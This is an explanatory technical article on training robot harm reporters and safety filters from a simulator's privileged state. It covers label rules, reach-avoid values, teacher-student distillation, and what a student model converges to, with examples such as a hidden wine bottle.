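# Training harm reporters on the hidden state of a simulator

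## What is privileged simulator state, and why train a harm reporter on it?

A simulator is a program that computes how a physical scene changes over time. Engineers use simulators to train and test robots and self-driving cars without risking real damage. The simulator stores a value for every quantity it models, including where each object is, how fast it moves, which surfaces touch and how hard they press. The real machine has only its cameras and joint sensors, so it can't read many of these values. Engineers call the values it can't read "privileged state".

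A harm reporter is a model that takes the inputs the machine does receive and outputs whether harm is happening or about to happen. Training one requires many examples labeled with the right answer, which privileged state easily provides. It is unclear how far people can trust such a reporter on a real machine, where there is no privileged state to check its answers against.

### State and observation

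The full state of the simulated scene at time step $t$ is $s_t$. The simulator takes $s_t$ and the robot's action $a_t$, computes the next state $s_{t+1}$, and renders an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image and a set of joint readings. *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026), a framework that adds damage to household robot simulators, describes this with the standard formalism, a partially observable Markov decision process. A transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ governs how the state changes, and an observation function $O(o \mid s)$ governs what the robot observes. Two quite different states can give the same observation, which causes most of the difficulty with harm reporters.

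The *Simulation* chapter of the manual for MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics, describes this state. The core of the state is a list of positions and velocities, plus the internal state of any motors or artificial muscles that have one. At each step the engine finds the contacts between bodies, computes the forces and accelerations, and integrates the accelerations over a short interval. The contacts and forces stay in memory afterwards, where a user's code can read them. A user can also save a state and rerun the simulation from it. The simulation is deterministic, so two copies that start from the same complete state, with the same inputs, give identical results.

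Reading out a hidden force takes a line or two of code. A sample printout in *Contact Sensor*, from the documentation for the robot-learning toolkit Isaac Lab, shows vertical forces of about 72 and 181 newtons on the hind feet of a simulated four-legged robot. NVIDIA's *Contact sensor*, about the related simulator Isaac Sim, lists what the program records for every contact: the two bodies, the position, the direction the surface faces and the impulse. NVIDIA keeps this record separate from its simulated touch sensor, whose readings match what a real single-cell contact pad would report. The same program therefore supplies both the privileged state and a realistic observation, and the engineer chooses which to give each model.

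### What a real robot could measure

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 learning methods for multi-fingered robot hands, defines privileged state as information that a simulator can supply and a robot cannot: object pose (position and orientation) and velocity, contact forces, mass, and friction. "Cannot" is too strong for several of these, which a robot could often measure if somebody paid for the equipment.

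Force is the clearest case. A commercial sensor that measures force and torque along all six axes typically costs several thousand US dollars, according to *EddyTac* (2026), and *ShapeForce* (2025) lists fragility as another reason why many researchers do without one. Laboratories have built cheaper sensors, and *Delta6* (2026) cites two designs with parts that cost about $30 and $50. Touch sensors for fingertips are cheaper still. Abuelsamen gives a manufacturing cost of about $15 each for one design, in batches of a thousand, yet counts only eight methods out of 113 whose deployed controller reads a touch sensor on the hand. Price alone evidently does not explain why so few methods use them. A force sensor in the wrist, whatever its price, measures the total load on the wrist, and cannot by itself separate the force on one particular object further along from everything else the arm is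 pushing against.

Temperature is easier to measure, at least for surfaces in view. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, mounted an infrared camera on a robot's wrist to track the temperature of a pan of wax as it heated. Measuring exact object poses takes more equipment. *PTLD* (2026) presents a method for training robot hands to work by touch. The researchers used a work cell with several cameras and put markers on the objects, but the paper still describes the resulting poses as noisy. Even objects inside a box can sometimes be measured. A group at the MIT Media Lab developed mmNorm, which reconstructs hidden shapes using millimetre-wave radar that passes through cardboard, fabric and plastic. MIT News reported in July 2025 that the group had tried it on more than 60 objects.

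Whether a variable is privileged depends on the sensors of the deployed machine. For example, a collision flag is privileged for a robot without touch sensing but partly observable for one with contact pads.

### A box, a shelf and a bottle

One example will serve throughout. A robot arm pushes a cereal box onto a kitchen shelf. A full glass bottle of wine stands at the back of the shelf, where the box hides it from the only camera. (The scene follows a task that Balaji and colleagues built, in which a wine bottle can fall behind the furniture and out of frame.)

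The state $s_t$ contains the angles and velocities of the arm's joints, the poses and velocities of the box and the bottle, their masses and friction, and a list of every contact and its force. The observation $o_t$ contains the camera image and the joint readings.

A label rule is the formula or program that turns privileged state into a harm label. Here, let $F_t$ be the total contact force on the bottle from everything except the shelf board under it. The rule is:

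$$y_t = 1 \text{ if } F_t > 20 \text{ newtons, and } y_t = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The rule leaves out the board because a full wine bottle weighs roughly 12 newtons and the board constantly pushes up on it with the same force. The number 20 is the engineer's choice. Limits of this form are common in robotics. For example, *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives "do not exceed 5 N on cable" as a rule a robot might have to obey.

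Suppose one simulated run goes as follows.

| Time | Force on the bottle | Label | What the camera shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 0 N | 0 | The box is halfway onto the shelf |
| 1.6 s | 3 N | 0 | The box is nearly in place |
| 1.9 s | 26 N | 1 | The box is in place |

At 1.9 seconds the box has pinned the bottle against the back wall. The image looks like a job well done.

Published label rules are often just as simple. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025), a simulated arm lifts a green block from between two red ones, and a red block counts as fallen once it leans to within 1 radian (about 57 degrees) of the ground. The arm may touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as they stay up. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) uses the simulator's yes-or-no collision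 labels in one environment, where the failure is a robot hand touching a bowl. In another, it uses the true distance to the nearest obstacle, also taken from the simulator.

### Where the reporter sits

The engineer runs the simulator many times and saves pairs $(o_t, y_t)$. The reporter trains on these pairs to estimate $y_t$ from $o_t$ alone, so privileged state can be used to compute the target but must never be an input. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explicitly warns against accidentally feeding a contact label or an exact velocity to a model that won't have it on the robot. A reporter trained with such a leak would score well in simulation but would not work outside it, because it would be missing an input it relies on.

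The reporter can take raw observations directly as input. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, built such reporters for two simulated tasks, passing a cube between two arms and inserting a peg. The robot had its own simple success check, computed from joint data, and Bedi kept only the episodes that passed it. The true outcome came from the simulator's record of where the object ended up, which the reporters never received. One reporter used 39 statistics of the arm joints' velocities. The other used the object's horizontal and vertical position in the final camera image and the area it covered. On peg insertion, the camera reporter caught 94 per cent of the episodes that had actually failed, and the joint-velocity reporter caught 65 per cent.

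Alternatively, the reporter can be an extra output on a world model, meaning a learned model that predicts what will follow from an action. A world model first compresses the observation into a latent state $z$, a list of internal numbers that summarises the situation, and then predicts how $z$ will change. Kim and colleagues write the parts compactly:

$$z = E(o), \qquad z' \sim f(z, a), \qquad r = \ell(z).$$

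$E$ is the encoder and $f$ the learned dynamics. The reporter $\ell$ gives a score $r$ that should be negative when the situation is unsafe. Nakamura and colleagues train it with a loss that penalises safe examples scoring below $+\delta$ and unsafe examples scoring above $-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small positive margin. Without the margin, the reporter could avoid any penalty by scoring every situation zero.

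A large advantage of a reporter on the latent state is that it can score a planned push before the arm moves. The world model predicts the latent states for the next second of the push, and the reporter scores them. A safety filter, which overrides a planned action when a reporter predicts harm, needs scores in advance like these. The disadvantage is that the reporter depends on the encoder. If $E$ discards all the image's information about the bottle, no reporter on top of $z$ can recover it, but a reporter with access to the raw image still might.

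### Why the simulator's values make attractive labels

Real failures are scarce even for teams that look for them. The industrial experiment in *FailureGen* (2026), a project on generating robot failure data, had 66 real recordings for training: 37 clean runs, ten missed pickups, eleven slips and eight drops. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) introduces its own dataset because so few existing ones were found. Zhang and colleagues report the same shortage for contact failures and near misses, and note that a robot exploring by trial and error can damage itself, its surroundings or people nearby.

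Producing failures in a simulator takes only computing time. Bedi shifted the objects by up to a centimetre or so, turned them slightly, varied the friction and let the physics run. Among 1,000 episodes that the robot's own check had passed, 397 were failures. *Guardian* (2025) builds failure datasets from both simulation and real robots, and it also contrasts controlled failures in simulation with real-robot data that takes human effort. *Building a Scalable, Reproducible, Evaluatable, and Closed-Loop Simulation Environment Foundation* (2026) recommends deliberate disturbances to produce failures without risking hardware. Because an engine like MuJoCo can restore a saved state, an engineer can also go back to the instant before the box touches the bottle and repeat the push at ten different speeds, with a label for each.

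Labelling takes almost no effort once the rule exists. For a toy car that had to avoid a circular obstacle, Nakamura and colleagues labelled the images from 2,000 simulated drives automatically, using the car's true position. For a real robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets, where the failure was a spill, they had no simulator state to read, so they labelled the recordings by hand. The automatic labels are also exact, but only in the sense that the program applies the same rule to the simulator's numbers every time, while human annotators can tire or disagree.

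The strongest attraction, to my mind the only one that money could not buy in some other way, is reach.

Anyone who labels the 1.9-second image of the shelf will mark it safe, but the simulator's label is 1. Balaji and colleagues ran into this problem while collecting demonstrations. Their interface shows the people steering the robot a running "health" bar for each object. A damage formula computes the bar from the simulator's state, so it drops even when the wine bottle falls where no camera points. Labels computed from the simulator's state might also help against the human-simulating reporter, a model that outputs what a person would believe from the same evidence.

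### Four places where error can enter

The label rule may not capture the harm, the simulator may compute the variable wrongly, the observation may not reveal it, and deployment may differ from simulation. Later sections cover each problem in detail, but the bottle example is enough to show how they differ.

A push of a few newtons near the top of a full bottle can tip it over. If the bottle lands on the shelf board and the wine runs out, the 20-newton rule records no harm, because it does not cover the board. Yet a steady press of 25 newtons that leaves the glass intact counts as harm. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), a benchmark for simulated robots that follow written directions through buildings, has a similar stated limit, since it measures whether contact occurred and not whether anything was physically harmed. The choice of rule can also change many of the labels. Under the benchmark's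 standard setting, a substitute rule based on the robot's displacement labelled as clean between 77.7 and 87.6 per cent of the episodes in which the physics engine had registered contact.

Even a sensible rule depends on the numbers that go into it. Simulators often use simpler shapes to compute contact than to render the image. Abuelsamen describes how a single convex hull, the smallest shape without hollows that encloses an object, fills the object's hollows with material that exists only in the collision model. A convex hull around a wine bottle, for example, fills the space beside the neck. If a box leaned into that space, the simulator would register a force on the bottle even though the rendered image showed a gap between them.

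Even with a perfect rule and perfect physics, the camera cannot see behind the box. The joint readings may or may not hold a trace of the extra resistance. Kim and colleagues tested a real case of missing information with their pan of wax, which the robot had to lift off a hotplate before it overheated. A safety filter that used only the ordinary camera failed in 85 per cent of trials, while one that also had the infrared camera succeeded in all 20.

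The last gap is between the simulator and a real robot. Bedi traced the success of the joint-velocity reporters to differences of about one part in a thousand. These are detectable in a simulator without sensor noise, but the noise in a real robot's sensors would hide them, so Bedi treats the scores as optimistic upper bounds. A drop in scores on a real robot is hard to measure because the label exists only in the simulator. When Balaji and colleagues moved their own controllers to a real arm, they could no longer read any object's health and had to judge safety by the breakages, spills and unsafe contacts that people could see.

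## How does a collision flag become a label for harm that has not happened yet?

A collision flag switches to 1 when the collision is already under way, which is too late for a safety filter. But a simulator can record a whole run, so an engineer can label earlier moments by what came after them. What a reporter can warn about depends on how far back the labels reach and on what the engineer assumes about the robot's behaviour in between.

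### Three labels for one push

In the earlier example, the push against the hidden bottle runs from 1.0 to 1.9 seconds, in ten 0.1-second steps. The force on the bottle exceeds 20 newtons only at step 10.

The simplest label is harm now, which is the label rule's own output $y_t$. A fixed-horizon label is 1 if harm occurs now or within the next $H$ steps:

$$y_t^{(H)} = \max\{y_t, y_{t+1}, \dots, y_{t+H}\}.$$

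The third label has no time limit. It is 1 if harm follows at any later point while a given policy (the rule that picks the robot's next action) stays in control. The table shows this label for a policy that keeps pushing and one that brakes at once, assuming the arm can still stop in time at step 8 but not at step 9.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
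| Harm now | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Harm within 3 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harm follows if the arm keeps pushing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harm follows if the arm brakes at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows describe the same moments under the same physics. They differ on eight steps out of ten because the arm does something different next.

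Harm-now labels can be used to make labels for future harm, but a good harm-now reporter doesn't guarantee a good warning. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* trained a harm-now reporter on the simulator's collision flags for a task in which a robot hand must not touch a bowl, then used the reporter's output to train a value for future harm. With one image encoder, the harm-now scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the flags, but the finished filter still allowed 4.6 steps in collision per episode, compared with 5.0 without a filter. With another encoder, the correlation was only 0.45, but the filter reduced collisions to 0.4 steps per episode.

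Fixed-horizon labels are easy to compute when the program has every object's position and velocity. In *Learning Agile Navigation in Crowded Environments for Quadruped Robots*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used obstacles' true positions and velocities to calculate which speeds, in each of 360 directions, would keep a robot clear of every obstacle for a set time. They then trained a network to estimate those speeds from five successive laser scans. In *Unleashing the Agility of Wheeled-Legged Robots for High-Dynamic Reflexive Obstacle Evasion*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) counted an object as a threat if it was approaching and its predicted closest distance within the horizon was under 15 centimetres. They also penalised the robot for dodging other objects, since a robot that dodged everything would otherwise score well.

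The choice of $H$ is the weak point. At 3 metres per second, a robot covers 90 centimetres in three 0.1-second steps, and it may need more room than that to stop. A longer horizon gives more warning but depends more on a forecast of how everything will move.

### Reach-avoid values

A value with no time limit avoids that choice, but it has a loophole of its own: a robot that never moves never hits anything. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, closed it by requiring the robot to reach a goal as well as avoid failure on the way. He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Agile But Safe*, adapted the idea to a four-legged robot that runs at up to 3.1 metres per second. For a state $s$, and the state $s'$ to which the policy leads next, their value satisfies

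$$V(s) = \gamma \max\{\zeta(s),\ \min\{g(s), V(s')\}\} + (1-\gamma)\max\{g(s), \zeta(s)\}.$$

Low values are good, the reverse of the latent-state scores that Nakamura and colleagues used. The failure function $\zeta(s)$ is positive in a failure state and negative elsewhere. The goal function $g(s)$ is positive until the robot reaches the goal, and zero or negative once it is there. The inner minimum, $\min\{g(s), V(s')\}$, is therefore low if the robot is at the goal now or if it reaches the goal without failing from the next state on. Taking the maximum with $\zeta(s)$ makes a failure now override any success later.

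The last term depends only on the present state. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives this term a small weight. Hsu and colleagues interpret $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the run ends at this step. If it does end, the robot has succeeded only if it is already at its goal and not in a failure state.

Without the discount, the equation may have more than one solution. Suppose a robot stands still forever, short of its goal and touching nothing, with $\zeta = -1$ and $g = 1$. Its state never changes, so the undiscounted equation is $V = \max\{-1, \min\{1, V\}\}$, which every number from −1 to 1 satisfies. With any $\gamma$ below 1, the only solution is $V = 1$. Hsu and colleagues proved that repeated updates converge with discounting. They also proved that discounting is cautious, because it can only shrink the set of states that count as good, and that the shrinkage vanishes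 as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

The standing robot has harmed nothing, yet it has the worst possible value. A positive reach-avoid value means that the run will either crash or fail to reach the goal, so reading it as a harm report produces false alarms when a run harmlessly fails to arrive.

### From flag to reporter in Agile But Safe

He et al. trained two policies in simulation. The agile policy runs towards the goal and has learned some obstacle avoidance. The recovery policy follows velocity commands, such as to slow down or turn, and takes over when the agile policy is heading for a collision. The reporter's output determines which policy is in control.

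The reporter's training begins with a rule that defines an "undesired collision" as a collision on the robot's base, thighs or calves, or a horizontal collision on a foot, so ordinary footfalls don't count. The definition gives no minimum force. The failure function is $\zeta = +1$ in a step with an undesired collision and $-1$ in every other step. The recovery policy trains under a looser rule, which lets it put its knees on the ground to brake as hard as possible, even though the same contact can count as a failure for the other policy.

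For the goal function, He and colleagues used $g = \tanh(\log(d/0.5))$, where $d$ is the distance to the goal in metres. This is negative within half a metre of the goal.

Suppose the robot is about 5 metres from its goal, so that $g$ is about 0.98, and hits a box at step 10. Ignoring the tiny discount, the value at step 10 is 1. At step 9 it is $\max\{-1, \min\{0.98, 1\}\} = 0.98$, and the same calculation gives roughly 0.98 for each step back to step 1. In theory, then, the one collision flag at step 10 is enough to mark every earlier step as bad.

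The raw flag worked poorly in practice. When He and colleagues mapped the trained reporter's values around three obstacles, the values failed to indicate collisions at the obstacles' sides and were misleadingly low in pockets directly in front of them. They attribute this to the flag's sudden jump from −1 to +1, because the theory assumes a failure function that changes gradually. They therefore relabeled the ten steps ending in each collision as −0.8, −0.6, −0.4 and so on up to 1.0.

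The equation suggests a more concrete reason why softening helps. During training, the target for each step includes the network's own earlier estimate for the next step. With the raw flag, only the collision step has a target that stays positive whatever the network estimates. If the network's estimate for the step before is too low, the error passes back through the whole approach. Softening gives the targets for the last five steps a positive minimum. It also counts four steps in which the robot touched nothing as failures, only because a collision followed.

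To collect data, He and colleagues ran the finished agile policy through 200,000 simulated episodes, with obstacles placed as in its hardest training level. They set $\gamma$ to 0.999999 and treated the value after the final step as infinitely bad, so a run that ended short of the goal got a positive value. They gave the reporter the robot's velocity and turning rate, the position of the goal, and the distances to obstacles along 11 horizontal rays, but left out the joint angles to prevent overfitting.

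On the robot, the recovery policy takes over whenever the reporter's output is −0.05 or higher. The theoretical boundary is 0, and the margin allows for errors in the learned value. The margin's exact size hardly mattered, as the collision rate stayed between 4.3 and 5.8 per cent for thresholds from −0.001 to −0.1.

The system also uses the reporter during a recovery, when it searches for the velocity command that brings the robot closest to its goal while keeping the predicted value below −0.05. Because this value describes the agile policy, that policy should be able to resume safely from any velocity that passes the test.

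### True distances in training, estimated ones on the robot

The 11 ray distances are also privileged state. The simulator computes them exactly, but the real robot has only a depth camera. The reporter can still take them as input, despite the rule that privileged state must never be an input, because another network estimates the same 11 numbers at deployment.

He and colleagues trained this network on simulated depth images paired with the true distances, a simple case of teacher-student training. They replaced the training cylinders with objects of many shapes. They also blurred, flipped and partly erased the images and added noise to make them more like real camera output. The rays cover only the 90 degrees in front of the robot. Computing them takes much less computation than rendering images, which let the policy and the reporter train faster.

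The reporter learned from perfect distances but has to work with the distance network's imperfect estimates. If the network misses an object, the reporter has no other source of information about it.

### Fewer collisions, more timeouts

He and colleagues tested the system in simulation with eight obstacles in an area 5.5 by 4 metres, a more crowded layout than most of those used in training. Each figure below is an average over three training runs, with 10,000 test episodes.

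| | Agile policy alone | With reporter, raw flag | With reporter, softened flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 77.3% | 81.7% | 79.1% |
| Collided | 21.7% | 14.7% | 5.7% |
| Ran out of time | 1.0% | about 4% | 15.2% |
| Average speed when successful | 2.39 m/s | 2.27 m/s | 2.08 m/s |

The softened reporter removed about three quarters of the collisions. The success rate barely changed, though, because timeouts rose by 14 percentage points while collisions fell by 16. In effect, the system mostly replaced crashes with runs in which the robot stayed safe but never arrived. That is an improvement if a crash is much worse than a timeout, but the collision rate alone doesn't show the tradeoff. He and colleagues attribute the timeouts to obstacles so dense that the robot gets stuck among them.

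The system was tested on a real Unitree Go1 robot in a dim, narrow corridor, a hall with furniture and an outdoor playground, and succeeded in at least 9 of 10 runs in each place. The one collision in the corridor happened because the distance network missed an object in the poor light.

These are strong results for a system with no real-world training, but ten runs per place is a small sample. A robot that fails one run in four would still complete all ten about 6% of the time. The runs also test the whole system, including an agile policy that avoids many obstacles by itself, so they don't show how often the reporter's warnings were correct.

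### A value belongs to the policy that produced it

All 200,000 episodes came from one agile policy, so the labels record where that policy fails. If the engineers retrain it to corner more sharply, some states that used to end in a crash become safe, and their old labels are wrong. If they retrain it to run faster, some states labelled safe now end in a crash, and these errors are dangerous. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024) makes this objection to Agile But Safe, arguing that the safety part needs retraining every time somebody fine-tunes the policy.

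He and colleagues accepted the restriction for practical reasons. Hsu and colleagues' original equation also takes a minimum over every action available at each step, so its value describes the best possible policy. Fixing the policy removes that search and lets engineers record the episodes first and train on them afterwards, which is more stable.

Wu and colleagues later ran into the problem when comparing their own method with Agile But Safe among moving obstacles. The value network did not converge there, so they retrained the agile policy and kept the original value network, which had learned from a different policy. This combination collided in 13.8 to 44.2 per cent of runs across five simulated environments. The test doesn't isolate the effect of using a stale value network, because the network had also never trained with moving obstacles, but it shows how easily a published reporter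 can end up being used with a policy other than the one it learned from.

A value also depends on the physics in which the policy ran. *Bridging Adaptivity and Safety* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the Agile But Safe paper, retested that method on a real robot. It succeeded in 7 of 8 runs under normal conditions, but in only 1 of 8 with a 5-kilogram load, 3 of 8 on a wet grass slope and 0 of 8 on a very slippery floor. The original paper had shown the robot walking on icy snow and carrying 12 kilograms, but carrying a load is evidently easier than dodging boxes while carrying it.

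### What later work has changed

Zhong and colleagues kept the reach-avoid value, still specific to one agile policy, but gave it more information. They trained an estimator to infer the robot's load, balance and floor friction from its recent movements, using the simulator's true values as labels, and fed the estimates to both the agile policy and the reporter. At first they trained the estimator only on the agile policy's movements, so it was less accurate whenever the recovery policy took over. Retraining it on runs in which the two policies alternated cut collisions in simulation from 3.1 to 1.1 per cent. In the real tests, the new system succeeded in 8, 7, 5 and 6 of 8 runs under the same four conditions.

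Lin and colleagues removed that dependence by again assuming the best possible control. Their value marks a state as unsafe only if no sequence of commands could avoid a collision under the worst disturbances within an estimated limit. The same filter can then guard any controller. In *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, Li (2026) trained a value of this kind for a humanoid robot from camera images and laser scans, and deployed it after further training on real trajectories.

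*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) replaces the learned value with a direct check of whether the robot, if it began to stop now, would stop without hitting anything. The program tests 120 laser distances at each of 20 future moments. Because the stopping manoeuvre is fixed, the answer remains valid when the task policy changes. The filter is also active while the task policy trains, so the policy learns to work with it. A real four-legged robot succeeded in 73.3 per cent of runs on one map and 76.7 per cent on another.

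In the bottle example, both approaches correspond to the table's last row, which stays at 0 until step 9. At step 5 the arm is on course to crush the bottle, but the label is still 0 because the arm could stop. Such a label is right for a safety filter, which has to decide when to intervene, but it gives a harm reporter little information about whether harm is actually coming.

Another option is to make new predictions on the robot. *Shield-Loco* (2026) describes a filter that predicts about 150 physics steps ahead, three times a second, while the walking policy stays frozen. Predicting with the current policy avoids stored labels that can become outdated, but it requires a physics model and the position of every relevant obstacle while the robot is moving.

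*Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded collisions to train the value estimate but not the policy, which imitates only successful runs. Training on both kinds of run without this separation may increase collisions. In simulated tests, a standard method collided 12.3 per cent of the time when trained only on successful runs and 14.8 per cent when collision runs were added, though the spread between runs was about as large as the difference.

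The reach-avoid equation does not account for what happens after the robot reaches its goal, a flaw that *Agile But Safe* inherits. Once $g(s)$ is zero or negative, the inner minimum is too, so a robot that touches its goal and then falls over still has a good value. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) demonstrates the consequence with a four-legged robot that has to jump a 25-centimetre gap. A reach-avoid filter often got the robot to the far side, where it could still fail on landing or while regaining its balance. A filter that also required the robot to stay safe after arriving had a significantly higher success rate over 1,000 simulated episodes.

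## How can a reporter that sees only sensor data learn from one that sees everything?

Machine-learning researchers studied how to train models with information that is unavailable when the models are used, and they did so well before roboticists took up the problem. A short calculation shows what a model trained this way will learn.

### From oncologists' reports to driving simulators

Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist proposed "learning using privileged information" in 2009. Their method adds a third item, $x^*$, to the usual training input $x$ and label $y$. A teacher supplies $x^*$ only during training. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a biopsy. The input is the biopsy image, the privileged item is an oncologist's written report on it, and the label is whether the tissue is cancerous. After training, the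 classifier gets only the image.

Vapnik and Vashist built their method on the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. On difficult data, some training examples fall on the wrong side, so training must also estimate how much error to allow for each one. The teacher's information helps with those estimates. In the ideal case, the error then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ examples instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a thousand examples could achieve the accuracy that would otherwise require a million.

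Lopez-Paz and colleagues combined this with distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's output probabilities. In their "generalised distillation", a teacher first learns to predict $y$ from $x^*$. It then gives a probability $t$ for every training example, and a student $f$ that receives only $x$ minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell(y, f(x)) + \lambda\,\ell(t, f(x)),$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the student follows the teacher over the raw label. With a simulator, engineers can often skip the teacher's training, because the label rule already computes the answer from privileged state.

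*Learning by cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The teacher received a bird's-eye map with the true positions of lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians, and output a few points for the car to drive through. The student received only a forward camera's images, the car's speed and a navigation command, and learned to output the same points. The student was the first system to complete every task in the original CARLA benchmark.

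The two-stage arrangement was not enough by itself. On one set of routes, a student that only copied the teacher on recorded drives succeeded 16 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a camera model trained directly on the demonstrations. Success rose to 64 per cent when the teacher also labelled situations the student's own driving had led to. It rose to 96 per cent when the teacher instead gave its answer for every possible command at once ("turn left", "go straight"), and to 100 per cent with both. The benefit came from a teacher that could answer in any situation. A label rule can do this too, including in situations a robot would reach only through its own mistakes.

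### What the student converges to

Let $h(s)$ be the label for state $s$, either 0 or 1. Many states can produce the same observation $o$, and the student must give one output $q$ for all of them. Write $p = E[h(s) \mid o]$ for the average label over those states. The expected cross-entropy loss is

$$L(q) = -p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q).$$

Its derivative, $-p/q + (1-p)/(1-q)$, is zero only at $q = p$. Squared error has the same minimum, since the expected loss equals $\mathrm{Var}(h \mid o) + (p-q)^2$ and the student can only change the second term. Given enough data and a flexible enough network, the student therefore converges to

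$$q(o) = E[h(s) \mid o],$$

which is the probability of harm given what the sensors show.

Suppose 1,000 simulated pushes end with the same joint readings and the same image of a cereal box in place, and in 100 of them the box is crushing the hidden bottle. Although every run has an exact label, the reporter will output 0.1 for all of them, and more training won't enable it to distinguish the harmful runs. 0.1 is still the correct probability, because harm occurs in a tenth of the situations that look like this.

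The average is over the training runs, so it depends on how the engineer chose them. If half the training runs are harmful but harm occurs in only 1 per cent of real situations, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of about 0.01, assuming that harmful and harmless runs otherwise look as they do in reality.

The reporter's output also depends on the loss. Chen and colleagues trained on absolute error, which teaches a model to predict the median. That is reasonable for points on a road, but a harm reporter trained this way would output 0 whenever harm was less likely than not, so the warning of 0.1 would disappear. Nakamura and colleagues trained their latent-state reporter with a margin loss that averages over safe and unsafe examples separately. For a given observation, the score that minimises this loss is "unsafe" whenever the probability of harm exceeds the share of unsafe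 examples in the training data. This rule is cautious when harm is rare, but the score only classifies the observation as safe or unsafe and can't be read as a probability.

### When a trained teacher adds something

A teacher trained on privileged state outputs a probability, whereas the raw label is 0 or 1. If the teacher's probabilities are accurate, a student trained to match them converges to the same average as one trained on raw labels, but may need fewer examples. For instance, whether a rocking bottle topples in the next three seconds depends partly on chance, which the teacher's probability has already averaged out. The 20-newton rule is a fixed formula of the present state, so there is no chance to average out and the teacher offers no such advantage.

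Lopez-Paz and colleagues tested several kinds of privileged information on artificial data, with 200 training examples of 50 numbers each. The table shows the percentage of new examples that each model classified correctly.

| What the teacher received | Teacher | Student alone | Student with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact quantity behind noisy labels | 96 | 88 | 95 |
| The three inputs that matter, the same three every time | 98 | 89 | 97 |
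| The three inputs that matter, a different three each time | 96 | 55 | 56 |
| A noise-free copy of the student's inputs | 90 | 68 | 70 |

In the first two rows, the student's input already contained everything it needed, and the teacher helped it find the pattern sooner. The last row is most like the hidden bottle example. There, the teacher's data lacked noise that the student would still face in use, but the two-point gain was not statistically significant. In a separate test on images of handwritten digits, the teacher helped less as the training set grew. Simulated examples are easy to generate, so training a separate teacher is probably not worthwhile for many harm reporters.

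### Why copying a teacher's actions is riskier

Learning an average works for harm labels, because the average is a probability, but the average of a teacher's actions may be a bad action. Suppose the bottle is equally often slightly left or slightly right of the box's path. A teacher that reads the bottle's position steers the box 10 centimetres the other way. A student that can't see the bottle and trains on squared error learns the average of the two actions, so it steers the box straight ahead into the bottle. If the student instead learns the teacher's whole distribution of actions, it chooses a side at random and hits the bottle about half the time.

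A sensible robot would first move its camera to look behind the box. The teacher never does, since it already has the bottle's position, so no demonstration contains that action. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) describes such mismatches between expert drivers and their students in CARLA. The experts react to road users that the student can't see. They also know other vehicles' exact speeds and accelerations, so they drive in ways that work for them but are dangerous to imitate. Nguyen and colleagues took away some of the experts' privileged information, and students trained on the new demonstrations drove better than any previous system in CARLA.

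A reporter avoids the problem only because it doesn't act. If it outputs 0.1 for the shelf, the bottle may be hidden from the camera, or it may be in full view with a one in ten chance of falling. The robot should look again in the first case, but it can't tell the two cases apart from the number alone.

### Labels, teacher outputs or hidden variables

Engineers can train a student to predict the harm label, match a teacher's outputs, or reconstruct the simulator's privileged variables. The last option seems the most informative, since anyone who knows the force on the bottle can apply the 20-newton rule.

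Reconstructing the hidden state and then applying a rule to it can lose warnings, because applying the rule to an average force can give a different result from averaging the rule's outputs. If the force is 40 newtons in 100 of 1,000 identical-looking runs and zero in the rest, a network trained on squared error reconstructs a force of 4 newtons. The rule then gives 0, whereas a reporter trained on the label gives 0.1. To avoid this, the network would have to predict the whole distribution of possible forces.

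Experiments with driving systems support the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues trained one network to predict the teacher's map from the camera image and another to drive from the predicted map. In a new town and new weather, the combined system succeeded on 62 per cent of routes at best, compared with 100 per cent for the student that matched the teacher's output. When images differed slightly from the training data, the first network predicted wrong maps, and the second failed when it used them.

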